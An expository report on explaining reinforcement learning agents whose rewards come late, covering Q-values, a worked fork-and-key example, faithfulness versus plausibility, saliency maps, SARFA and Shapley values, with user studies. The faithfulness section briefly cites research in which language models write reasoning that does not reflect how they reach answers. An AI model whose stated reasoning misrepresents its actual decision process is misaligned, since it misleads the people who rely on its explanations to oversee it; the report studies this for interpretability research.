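# Explaining reinforcement learning agents whose rewards come late: methods, user studies and their limits

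## How agents learn from late rewards, and why their choices are hard to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have used such agents to play games, steer robots and plan medical treatment. Explainable reinforcement learning is the attempt to tell people why an agent acts as it does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers on the subject.

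The practical reason to explain an agent's choices is that people must decide whether to rely on them. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, expect doctors to hesitate to use a treatment-planning agent that nobody understands. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a navigation agent that sends a driver off the obvious road without giving a reason. The driver cannot tell whether the agent has made a mistake or is avoiding a traffic jam. Much of the difficulty in this field arises because the agent acts now for a reward that comes late, while the person watching can see only what is happening now.

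### States, rewards and values

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, sets out the formal problem in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and a new state. A run with a natural end, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, is called an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. In most current systems, a neural network encodes this rule, so nobody can read it directly.

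The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. If an agent picked up a key three steps ago and a locked door is ahead, its state has to include that it has the key.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

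Here r₁ is the reward for the action the agent is about to take, r₂ the reward for the action after it, and so on. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. An exercise in their textbook describes a maze robot that earns +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discount. The robot shows no sign of improving, because every escape, however slow, has a return of 1.

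The return depends on both chance and the agent's later choices, so the agent estimates the expected return. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes that action now and follows that policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can choose the best action without looking further ahead, by taking the one with the highest Q-value.

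The return from any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after. In small problems, anyone who knows the rules of the task can therefore compute values easily by starting at the end of an episode and working backwards.

### The fork example

At a fork, an agent can go RIGHT or LEFT. If it goes RIGHT, it gets a coin worth +1 immediately and the episode ends. LEFT is the first of five moves along a passage. On the second move, the agent picks up a key. On the third, it crosses a hot tile and receives −2 with probability one half, or −1 on average. Nothing happens on the fourth. On the fifth, it opens a door and receives +10, and the episode ends. At every step inside the passage, the agent can choose FORWARD to make the next move or WAIT to stay in place for one step with no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

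If an agent always goes FORWARD once it is in the passage, the value just before the door is 10. One move earlier it is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Before the hot tile it is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, and before the key it is 0.9 × 7.1 = 6.39. At the fork, LEFT is worth 0.9 × 6.39 = 5.751 and RIGHT is worth 1, so the agent should go LEFT. Waiting never helps, because each WAIT multiplies the value of everything still to come by 0.9.

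The agent's choice depends on the discount factor γ as well as on the room. When γ is below about 0.61, the same calculation leads the agent to choose the coin.

The agent trains in many rooms of two kinds, and from the fork it can see which kind it is in. Half the rooms have a key and a blue wall. The other half have no key and a grey wall. Without a key the door stays shut, and the fifth move ends the episode with nothing. All that LEFT then offers is the hot tile, which makes it worth 0.9² × (−1) = −0.81, and RIGHT is the best action. (An agent that went LEFT and then waited for ever in front of the tile would collect 0, still less than the coin.)

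| Move | What happens | Q-value with a key | Q-value without a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (LEFT) | Enters the passage | 5.751 | −0.81 |
| 2 | Picks up the key, if there is one | 6.39 | −0.9 |
| 3 | Crosses the hot tile: costs 2, half the time | 7.1 | −1 |
| 4 | Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | Opens the door for +10, if it has the key | 10 | 0 |
| RIGHT, at the fork | Takes the coin | 1 | 1 |

An agent that always went LEFT would average a reward of about 2.47 per room. One that goes LEFT only in rooms with a key averages about 3.38, so training favours agents that can tell the rooms apart.

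### Learning when the reward comes late

The agent starts with none of these numbers and has to estimate them from experience. It can average the returns that followed each action, or it can correct its estimates as it goes. A widely used rule of the second sort is Q-learning, which Saulières writes as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches, and "max" takes the highest current estimate in that state. The bracket is the gap between the new estimate, based on the step the agent just took, and the old one, and α (alpha) sets how much of that gap each update corrects.

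An agent in a room with a key starts with every estimate at zero. One trip to the RIGHT raises the estimate for the coin. The first successful trip through the passage earns +10, but this raises only the estimate for the last move. The next trip can carry some of the +10 back to the fourth move, and the trip after that can carry some to the third. It takes at least five complete trips for any of the +10 to reach the estimate for LEFT. The first trip has to happen by luck or deliberate exploration, because an agent that has found the coin and always takes the action with the higher estimate will never see the door.

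In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) distinguish exploration, through which an agent first reaches a reward, from credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions produced that reward. They trace the credit assignment question to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They also cite several standard algorithms that struggle to learn from a handful of isolated successes.

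An action can also be optimal without contributing to the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a toy problem in which the first action alone determines whether the agent will be rewarded. Every later action counts as optimal, because no alternative would do better, but none of them contributes to the reward. An explanation that credited the last few moves before the reward would therefore be wrong. Later research has produced many ways to assign credit to earlier steps, but a policy can work very well without anyone, including its designers, knowing which steps mattered.

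Designers sometimes reward the agent earlier, but this is risky. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that was also rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose. In their view, the reward should define what the agent is to achieve and leave open how. That is sound engineering, but it makes the agent's individual moves harder to explain because nobody wrote down a reason for them.

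Late rewards are often also rare, and Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature confuses the two problems. A delayed reward arrives many steps after the action that earned it, while a sparse reward signal is zero at almost every step. A heating controller that earns a reward every minute for a building's temperature, when each setting takes an hour to have its effect, gets constant but delayed feedback. If only one of a thousand levers gives a reward, and gives it as soon as it is pulled, the feedback is immediate but sparse. The fork example has delay but only mild sparsity, because the coin is one step away and the hot tile often carries a penalty. If the passage were five hundred moves long and had no coin, the agent would face both problems.

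Rewards can come late for two reasons, which call for different explanations. In the passage, LEFT leads to a reward only if the agent then picks up the key, keeps moving and opens the door, so a good explanation has to mention those later moves. In other tasks, the early action alone determines the outcome, which simply takes a long time to appear, so a good explanation has to leave out the steps in between.

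Learning from late rewards is not a solved problem that explanation methods can take for granted. *SpikeCredit* (2026), which proposes a learning method built on spiking neurons, still calls sparse rewards a fundamental challenge, because many different step-by-step accounts fit the same final outcome. The outcome alone therefore cannot show which steps caused it and which were incidental. The same difficulty applies to people observing the agent.

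### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

Most methods for explaining machine learning were developed for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a bank's program that refuses a loan. The applicant can ask what would have had to be different in the application for the program to approve it. That question can be answered from the application and the program alone.

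A classifier also learns from examples labelled with the right answer, but the agent at the fork had no such labels. It learned from a +10 that arrived four moves after LEFT. That reward measures how well things went but does not show which move deserves the credit. Whether LEFT is correct depends on the discount and on what the agent does next. An explainer therefore cannot start from the right answer and show how the agent reached it.

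Moreover, the reason for the action lies in later steps. A picture that marks the parts of the input that most affected the agent's choice might highlight the key, but it would not show the +10 behind the door or the even chance of a burn on the way. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) similarly object that techniques designed for classifiers and similar models neglect the sequence of steps.

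The agent's own numbers are not much more informative. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that a Q-value adds up rewards over many possible futures, so it doesn't show when and where the agent expects them. They think this is especially troublesome when rewards come late. The Q-value of 5.751 would be the same if LEFT gave that whole reward immediately. It is also not the return from any possible run. An agent that goes straight through gets a discounted return of 6.561 if the tile stays cool and 4.941 if it burns, and 5.751 is the average of the two.

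Part of the reason for an agent's choice is its own future behaviour. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that picking up a key has no point unless the policy goes on to open the door. If the policy is changed so that the agent takes the key and then waits for ever, LEFT is worth 0 in the same room. The explanation "It went left because opening the door gives a reward of 10" therefore relies on the unstated assumption that the agent will go on to open the door.

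Finally, an agent's actions affect which states it encounters, whereas a program that classifies photographs gets the same next photograph even if it misreads the current one. An agent that always goes RIGHT never enters the passage, so its estimates for the hot tile come from a few chance visits early in training. The network produces an output for any input, so it will still give an answer if someone asks what the agent would do there, but that answer is based on very little training. This also makes explanations hard to check, because situations collected by watching the agent include only the places it chose to go.

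Qing and colleagues perhaps go too far in concluding that the usual categories for explaining classifiers are inappropriate for reinforcement learning. Finding which parts of an input affected an agent's choice still explains something about the agent, though most users have a broader question in mind.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

The field has not agreed on what an explanation is. The definitions that Qing and colleagues collect include one based on how well a person can understand the agent's decision and another based on how consistently a person can predict it. This report uses a broad working definition, in which an explanation is an account that offers a person the reason for an agent's behaviour. It can be a sentence, a chart, a video clip or a simpler model. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the behaviour.

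A convincing explanation of an agent's choice may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the agent made the choice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper is about programs that process language, but its argument also applies to reinforcement learning agents. It describes a hypothetical program that answers questions and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. The program highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and distrust the others, so the highlights help them make better decisions even though they have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

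They also describe a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

A user might watch the agent go LEFT at the fork and read that it did so to fetch the key, which opens a door worth 10. Going LEFT does lead to the key, and the key does open the door, but the explanation is wrong if the policy merely follows the colour of the wall. Watching the agent in the training rooms would not reveal this, because every training room with a key also has a blue wall.

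An explanation can also fail by describing the task correctly when the agent has it wrong. Suppose that early in training the estimate for LEFT is still 0.4, because little of the +10 has worked its way back, and the agent takes the coin in a room with a key. A faithful explanation would report the 0.4. Calling the coin the sensible choice would be wrong about the room, and citing the door would not describe how the agent chose. For much the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that checks of faithfulness should not use "correct" answers supplied by people, which test what a program ought to do. They would also exclude people's opinions of the explanation, because anyone who could already see how the program worked would not need it explained.

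Language models can describe their reasoning fluently, which has made the gap between an explanation and the actual decision process easier to see. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning can validly support its answer without describing how the model reached it. Researchers have also trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly.

Complete faithfulness is probably out of reach. Jacovi and Goldberg call it a "unicorn" because an explanation simplifies and so must lose something. They propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is, for which task and over which range of inputs. This is still difficult to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. The range of inputs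 matters a good deal for an agent, because an explanation of its choice at the fork that holds in every blue-walled room with a key may fail the first time a key appears in a room with a grey wall.

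## Deciding what to explain, and to whom

Even at the fork, where the agent has only two choices, people can want different explanations. A developer may suspect that the agent follows the wall colour and want to check this before moving it to new rooms. Someone working alongside the agent in the passage mainly needs to know where it will be in three moves. A supervisor who can order it to take the coin needs to know whether the door is worth the wait and the risk of a burn. An auditor may only want to know whether the agent ever crosses a hot tile, in any room, with nothing to gain.

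It makes sense to begin by writing down who the user is, what they are asking and which decision the answer should improve. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) make a similar argument in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, pointing out that an explanation that helps a researcher debug an agent may do nothing to help an end user judge how far to trust it.

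### Four users and their decisions

A developer has to decide what to change. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) list faults that they plan to plant in agents for a benchmark in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. One agent trains with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 and settles for small treasures nearby. Another learns to cool a data centre in summer and then has to run it in winter. The treasure agent needs a higher discount factor, while the cooling agent has no bug in its code and needs different training. A developer needs an explanation that distinguishes such cases, and usually has time to study technical output and run follow-up experiments.

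A person working beside the agent has much less time. Gyevnar and Towers call this teaming and illustrate it with a small game in which the agent controls a soldier and a human controls a villager. The soldier announces that it will cross a bridge because a skeleton is approaching from the south, and the villager moves closer to the soldier. The explanation covers only the next few moves, but it is useful because the human gets it before they happen.

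A professional who may overrule the agent, such as a doctor using a treatment-planning program, needs explanations that help distinguish good advice from bad, for example by showing the outcome the agent predicts for the patient. A more persuasive explanation is not necessarily better, because if it makes all advice more convincing, the doctor will follow more bad advice too.

Auditors tend to ask whether an agent ever breaks a rule. Video clips can prove that it does but can't rule it out. Saulières recommends borrowing from model checking, a set of techniques for testing whether a system satisfies a stated property, such as never taking an action that the user considers dangerous. Some of these techniques work from samples and return a degree of confidence. If a check fails, someone still has to work out why the agent broke the rule.

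*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that the people who need explanations do not always fall into clearly separate groups. The decision a person has to make is therefore a better guide than their job title, and it also affects how to test a tool. *ASQ-IT* (2023) describes a system that lets users search for clips of an agent's behaviour. Its developers tested how well 40 laypeople could formulate and understand queries, and ran a separate debugging study with people who knew some AI.

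The questions people ask depend on their task. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues had 20 experienced players watch a recorded match in pairs and told them, falsely, that one of the competitors was an AI. Of the 202 questions the researchers classified, 148 were about what was happening in the game and only 21 were about why the supposed AI had or hadn't done something. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found "why" questions to be the most in demand. The count may have been affected by the players talking to each other rather than to an explanation system. By contrast, when people had to repair a game-playing bot in *Interactive Explanations* (2021), about 69% preferred to use only "Why didn't?" questions, which let them compare the bot's choice with the one they thought best.

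### From the question to the method

Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain one action, one stretch of behaviour or the whole policy. At the fork, a user might ask why the agent went LEFT in this room, which of the five moves on a particular trip mattered most, or how the agent behaves across all rooms.

The survey counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain actions and only 13 that explain stretches of behaviour. Saulières suspects that researchers inherited this imbalance from work on classifiers, where a method explains either a single decision or the whole model. The shortage of work on stretches of behaviour is a problem for agents with late rewards, but it is somewhat smaller than the count suggests, because 31 of the 90 works on actions justify the action by its expected outcomes. Another 54 look for the features of the current state that influenced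 the choice.

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) separates an explanation's target, what the user wants explained, from its source, the information that explains it. The two can differ. When a supervisor asks why the agent went LEFT, the target is a single action, but much of the source is information about a door four moves later.

The choice of method also depends on what the explainer can access. Recorded behaviour (a log of states, actions and rewards) is usually the easiest to obtain. A simulator can show what would follow from actions the agent never took. Q-values and network weights come from inside the agent, and a customer who bought it may have neither. Retraining requires the original training set-up or something close to it. The table below draws on the methods in Saulières's survey.

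| Question | Type of explanation | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the choice, or a similar ranking of other inputs | The ability to run the policy on altered inputs, or the network weights; retraining if the map is built into the network |
| Why not that action? | A comparison of the two actions by kind of reward | Separate Q-values for each kind of reward, which usually means retraining |
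| | A similar state in which the agent would have chosen the other action | Recorded behaviour and an extra model trained on it, or the ability to run the policy on altered states |
| What does it expect to happen? | Likely future states, rewards or moves | A simulator, or an extra model trained to predict them |
| Which step mattered? | A ranking of the steps in one episode | Recorded episodes with their rewards, or a simulator |
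| What does it do in general? | Clips of important moments | Recorded behaviour and Q-values |
| | A stand-in policy: a readable model that imitates the original | Recorded behaviour, ideally with the ability to run the policy on further states |
| | A policy that is readable from the start | Retraining |

### Building a readable policy or explaining a finished one

If the agent hasn't been trained yet, its designers can avoid part of the problem by training a policy that people can read. This might be a set of rules, an equation, a short program or a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the state to choose an action. Saulières counts 54 works that learn such a policy directly and 34 that train one as a stand-in for an existing policy.

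Suppose the agent's actual policy at the fork is a one-line rule, "LEFT if the wall is blue, otherwise RIGHT". A developer can find the fault by reading it. A stand-in trained on recordings of an opaque agent might not reveal the fault, because "blue wall" and "key" predict the agent's choice equally well in every training room. The stand-in could therefore use the key even though the agent follows the wall.

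Readable policies also have drawbacks. They may earn less reward, though Saulières cites decision trees by Silva and colleagues that performed well against a neural network. They can also be hard to follow despite their format. One method in the survey expresses the policy in logical clauses but needs so many that it becomes hard to read. Trees that test individual pixels would be of little use, so some researchers first convert the image into a list of objects and their positions.

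A readable rule may also leave out the reason for an action. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, make this objection to an earlier method, which lists the conditions under which an agent takes each action but doesn't explain the action in terms of rewards or later states. Similarly, the rule "LEFT if there is a key" doesn't mention the door. A supervisor deciding whether to wait for the door would need to know about it, though an auditor checking the rule might not.

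### Making "a behaviour" precise

Some questions concern a habit, which is broader than a single action but narrower than the whole policy. In *BXRL*, Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. The song itself is fine, so explaining any one play would miss the problem, while an explanation of the whole policy would mostly cover what the service does properly and make the problem hard to find.

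They complain that researchers talk about explaining behaviour without defining it. In their account, a behaviour consists of actions that the agent tends to choose, and it recurs across episodes. It also comes in degrees and applies only to certain situations or kinds of action. They capture this with a behaviour measure, which is any function

m: Π → ℝ

that takes a policy from the set of possible policies Π and returns a number. A higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. To measure tailgating, for example, they collect situations in which a car is close behind another and average 1 − π(SLOWER | o) over them. Here π(SLOWER | o) is the probability that the policy slows down when it observes situation o. A policy that always slows down scores 0, and one that never does scores 1.

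The question "Why does the agent tailgate?" then becomes "Why is m(π) high?" Because the situations are fixed in advance, anyone with the policy can compute m(π) without running the car. If they also have access to the network, they can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect m(π). With a suitable method, they could use those results to search for the training experiences that strengthened the habit.

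The same notation can express a comparison. At the fork, a developer could define

m(π) = π(LEFT | key, blue wall) − π(LEFT | no key, grey wall).

An agent that reliably distinguishes the two kinds of training room scores 1, but the score doesn't show how the agent tells them apart. How much the developer can learn from the measure depends on the situations they choose. For example, if they change the second room to one with no key and a blue wall, an agent that relies on the key still scores 1, while an agent that relies on the wall scores 0.

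Rachum and colleagues demonstrate the idea in a driving simulator. They pick six situations in which the car's action led to a crash two time steps later, and measure how likely the policy is to choose those actions. Early in training, the agent learns to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane. Later it speeds up and crashes more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighs the penalties. The researchers infer this reason from the rewards. So far, *BXRL* offers a more exact way to specify which behaviour needs explaining, and describes how three existing methods could be adapted to explain a behaviour measure, but doesn't implement any.

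Choosing the situations is difficult, as they acknowledge. A measure that defines overtaking as a lane change 20 metres behind the next car would give a low score to a policy that changes lanes at 10 metres. A policy may also choose nonsensical actions in situations it never visits. The agent at the fork, for example, never enters the blue-walled room without a key.

Overtaking also takes several actions at different times, which is probably the most serious difficulty for agents with late rewards. A measure based only on LEFT would give a perfect score to an agent that enters the passage, picks up the key and then waits forever. Measuring whether the agent heads for the door would require situations from all five moves.

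### What people say they prefer

One way to decide what to explain is to ask users what they prefer. Van der Waa and colleagues, whose method contrasts the expected consequences of different choices, surveyed 82 people about an agent that had to reach the far corner of a grid while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. Participants saw example explanations in pairs, picked the one that helped them more to understand the agent, and said which properties had influenced their choice. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of single actions, and explanations that gave ample information to those that gave little.

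The researchers warn that the task was simple. The best next move was usually obvious, so explaining that move alone may have seemed trivial. People might feel differently about an explanation of a single move that looks wrong, such as walking past a coin.

The survey's participants had no decision to make about the agent, and the survey didn't test whether the explanations they preferred helped them understand it more accurately. Gyevnar and Towers observe that researchers often declare an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing it for its intended purpose and audience. The survey gives a reason to try explanations of strategy, but a person in the passage beside the agent may not have time to read one.

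### A specification for the fork

The supervisor at the fork may have good reason to overrule an agent that has made no mistake. The agent chooses the door because its discount factor is 0.9, but a supervisor in enough of a hurry to have a discount factor below about 0.61 should order it to take the coin. The explanation therefore has to show when each reward arrives, because Q-values alone don't show this.

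| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| User | A supervisor who knows the rules of the room but not machine learning |
| Decision | Let the agent go LEFT, or order it to take the coin |
| Question | Why LEFT rather than RIGHT in this room? |
| Target | One action |
| Content | RIGHT: +1 immediately. LEFT: an even chance of −2 on the third move, then +10 on the fifth, provided that the agent picks up the key and keeps going |
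| Type of explanation | Expected rewards for both actions, move by move |
| Access | The policy and a simulator, or retraining so that the agent predicts each reward separately |
| Evidence of success | The supervisor overrules more of the choices that are bad for the supervisor's purposes, without overruling more of the good ones |

By contrast, the developer who suspects that the agent is responding to the wall colour doesn't need to see the rewards, and would learn more from seeing which way the agent turns in a room with a key and a grey wall.

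## Finding which parts of the input drove a choice

The developer at the fork needs to know which parts of the input affect the agent's choice. One way to find out is to change part of the input, run the policy again and see whether the output changes. Researchers have mostly tried this on agents that play video games from images of the screen, and they usually show the results as a saliency map.

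### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, built their maps from single frames of a game as follows:

1. Pick a point on the screen and blur the area around it.
2. Run the network on the altered frame, leaving earlier frames as they were.
3. Record how far the output has moved from the output for the original frame.
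4. Repeat this across the screen and colour each point according to the size of the change.

The score for a point (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the frame blurred around (i, j), and π is the list of scores the network gives the actions before converting them to probabilities. Replacing π with the network's value estimate gives a second map, which shows which parts of the frame affect the predicted return.

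Greydanus and colleagues blur part of the image instead of covering it with a grey square, because a square removes information but also adds new edges. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain. However, blurring the middle of a plain blue wall leaves it blue, so a map of which parts of the image influenced the agent at the fork could miss the wall even if the wall alone decides the agent's choice. Painting one patch of the wall grey might not help either, because the network could still detect blue elsewhere.

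Later methods make this change in different ways. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four methods, including one that covers patches and another that uses thousands of random masks. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the blurring method, but adapts it to measure changes in a layer inside the network.

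### Scoring a feature for one particular action

A blur map records any change in the output, including changes that have little to do with the action the agent chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which a bishop move traps two enemy pieces. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so earlier methods highlight it. These methods also highlight a black pawn whose removal would improve a different move.

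Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), aims to leave out both pieces. A feature here is one item of the input, such as a square on the board. SARFA removes or alters the feature, which turns the state s into s′, and asks the agent for its Q-values again. It then turns the Q-values into relative preferences and measures how much the preference for the chosen action â has fallen:

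P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Removing the queen lowers all the Q-values by similar amounts, so Δp is small. To deal with the pawn, SARFA calculates the preferences among the other actions before and after the change. It measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when the two sets of preferences are identical. The final score is

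K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose an agent at the fork has the correct Q-values and bases them only on the key. With the key in view, LEFT is worth 5.751 and RIGHT is worth 1, so the preference for LEFT is 0.991. Without the key, LEFT is worth −0.81 and the preference falls to 0.141, so Δp is 0.851. RIGHT is the only other action, so D is 0 and K is 1. The key scores 0.92 and the wall scores 0. If the agent based the same Q-values on the wall instead, the wall would score 0.92 and the key would score 0.

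The score also depends on the units of reward. If every reward were a hundred times smaller, the agent would make the same choices, but the key would score only 0.03. SARFA is therefore better for ranking the features of one state than for comparing scores between tasks.

Puri and colleagues asked three strong chess players to mark the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their answers better than those from two earlier methods. SARFA also helped chess players solve puzzles. Neither result shows whether the maps accurately reflect how the program chose its moves.

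### Testing what people read into the maps

A map shows which parts of the input the output is sensitive to, but people have to interpret it. In Greydanus and colleagues' study, the map for a Pong agent highlighted the agent's own paddle but not the ball. They took this as a sign that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves against a predictable opponent, which may be right, but confirming it would take more than the map.

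*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims that 11 papers had supported with saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims so that an experiment could prove them wrong: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain concept, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then change the game, using a version of the Atari games that lets them move objects and alter the score. If the agent has learned the concept, the saliency should follow it when the objects move. They tested three claims this way, with three kinds of saliency map.

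In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The saliency map highlighted the area around a gap in the bricks, which led to the claim that the agent had learned to aim the ball through such tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the saliency depended on where the tunnel was.

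The other two claims came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used it to find its way. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or which changes would reduce its reward the most.

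Enemies also seemed to become more salient as they approached, which suggested that the agent was monitoring nearby threats. In the blur maps, an enemy's salience during normal play had a modest negative correlation with its distance, between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, they found no consistent effect on salience.

Atrey and colleagues tested one type of agent on two games and chose the claims themselves, so their results don't show how often saliency maps mislead people. The Breakout map may also have been accurate for the original frame, since an agent can respond to a gap in one place and ignore it in another. But the experiments did not support any of the three general claims, and the researchers conclude that the maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour and should not serve as explanations on their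 own.

### What the maps are good for

A saliency map can help a developer choose which experiment to run next. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed a strong player's next move, and trained one group of agents to copy that player with these hints and a second group with random hint pixels. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, because the first group relied on the hints. The researchers knew where to look because they had planted this fault, but the developer at the fork has a similar suspicion and could use a map the same way.

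Maps also helped the researchers understand why some agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly. The maps showed that several partly trained agents were not tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, where they found the likely reason: the agents received no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Changing one feature at a time can miss features that can each trigger the same choice. If an agent goes LEFT whenever it sees either a key or a blue wall, and both are present, removing only one changes nothing, so both score 0. Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of features.

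Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the result of a joint effort among the players. Imagine the players joining one at a time. Each player's contribution is the change in the result when they join, and their Shapley value φ is the average contribution over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here C is the group that joined before player i, and v(C) is the result that group achieves. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together, but none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

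Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total change in the result, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each player's shares are combined in the same proportions.

To explain an agent, Beechey and colleagues treat the features of the state as the players. They distinguish three results that the features can share:

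- **The action:** the probability that the agent takes a given action when it knows only some of the features.
- **The return actually obtained:** the average return if the agent acts on partial information in this state and follows its normal policy everywhere else.
- **The value estimate:** the return that the agent or an observer would predict from only some of the features.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, warned that applying Shapley values to the value estimate doesn't explain the agent's performance. The 2025 paper shows the difference with noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so the predicted return is 0 in every position and no square gets any credit for the estimate. But if the opponent is about to complete a line, the agent has to see those two marks to avoid losing,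 so they get the most credit for the return it obtains.

### The fork with a missing feature

Suppose the network at the fork goes LEFT exactly when the wall is blue, and the room has a key and a blue wall. The network has no rule for acting when the wall colour is missing, so the calculation has to fill in missing features, and its result depends on how it fills them in.

One option is to fill in the unknown features from training rooms that match the known ones. If neither feature is known, the probability of LEFT is 0.5, because half the rooms have blue walls. If only the key is known, every matching room has a blue wall, so the probability is 1. It is also 1 if only the wall is known or if both are. The key adds 0.5 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25, the same as the wall's.

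The alternative is to fill in missing features independently of the known ones. The key then gives no information about the wall, so the probability of LEFT stays at 0.5 until the wall is known. The key adds nothing in either order and gets 0, while the wall gets 0.5.

The same choice affects the other two quantities. If the agent moves through the passage normally after going LEFT, its expected return is 5.751, compared with 3.3755 if it chose LEFT or RIGHT at random. This difference of 2.3755 is divided among the features. The last row of the table assumes that the agent's value estimate is accurate and depends only on the key, even though its choice of action depends only on the wall.

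| What the features share | Filled in from matching rooms | Filled in independently |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of LEFT | Key 0.25, wall 0.25 | Key 0, wall 0.5 |
| Return actually obtained | Key 1.19, wall 1.19 | Key 0, wall 2.38 |
| Value estimate | Key 1.19, wall 1.19 | Key 2.38, wall 0 |

The key scores 0 for the return obtained, which is easy to misread because the door won't open without the key. The calculation hides the key from the agent but leaves it in the room, so the score measures how much the agent's choice improves when it has information about the key. If the agent never uses that information, the score is 0.

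Filling in from matching rooms gives the key credit because the wall's colour can be predicted from it. The resulting values measure how useful each feature is for predicting the network's choice, whether or not the network uses that feature. An agent that really followed the key would also get 0.25 for each feature, so the developer can't use these values to answer the question.

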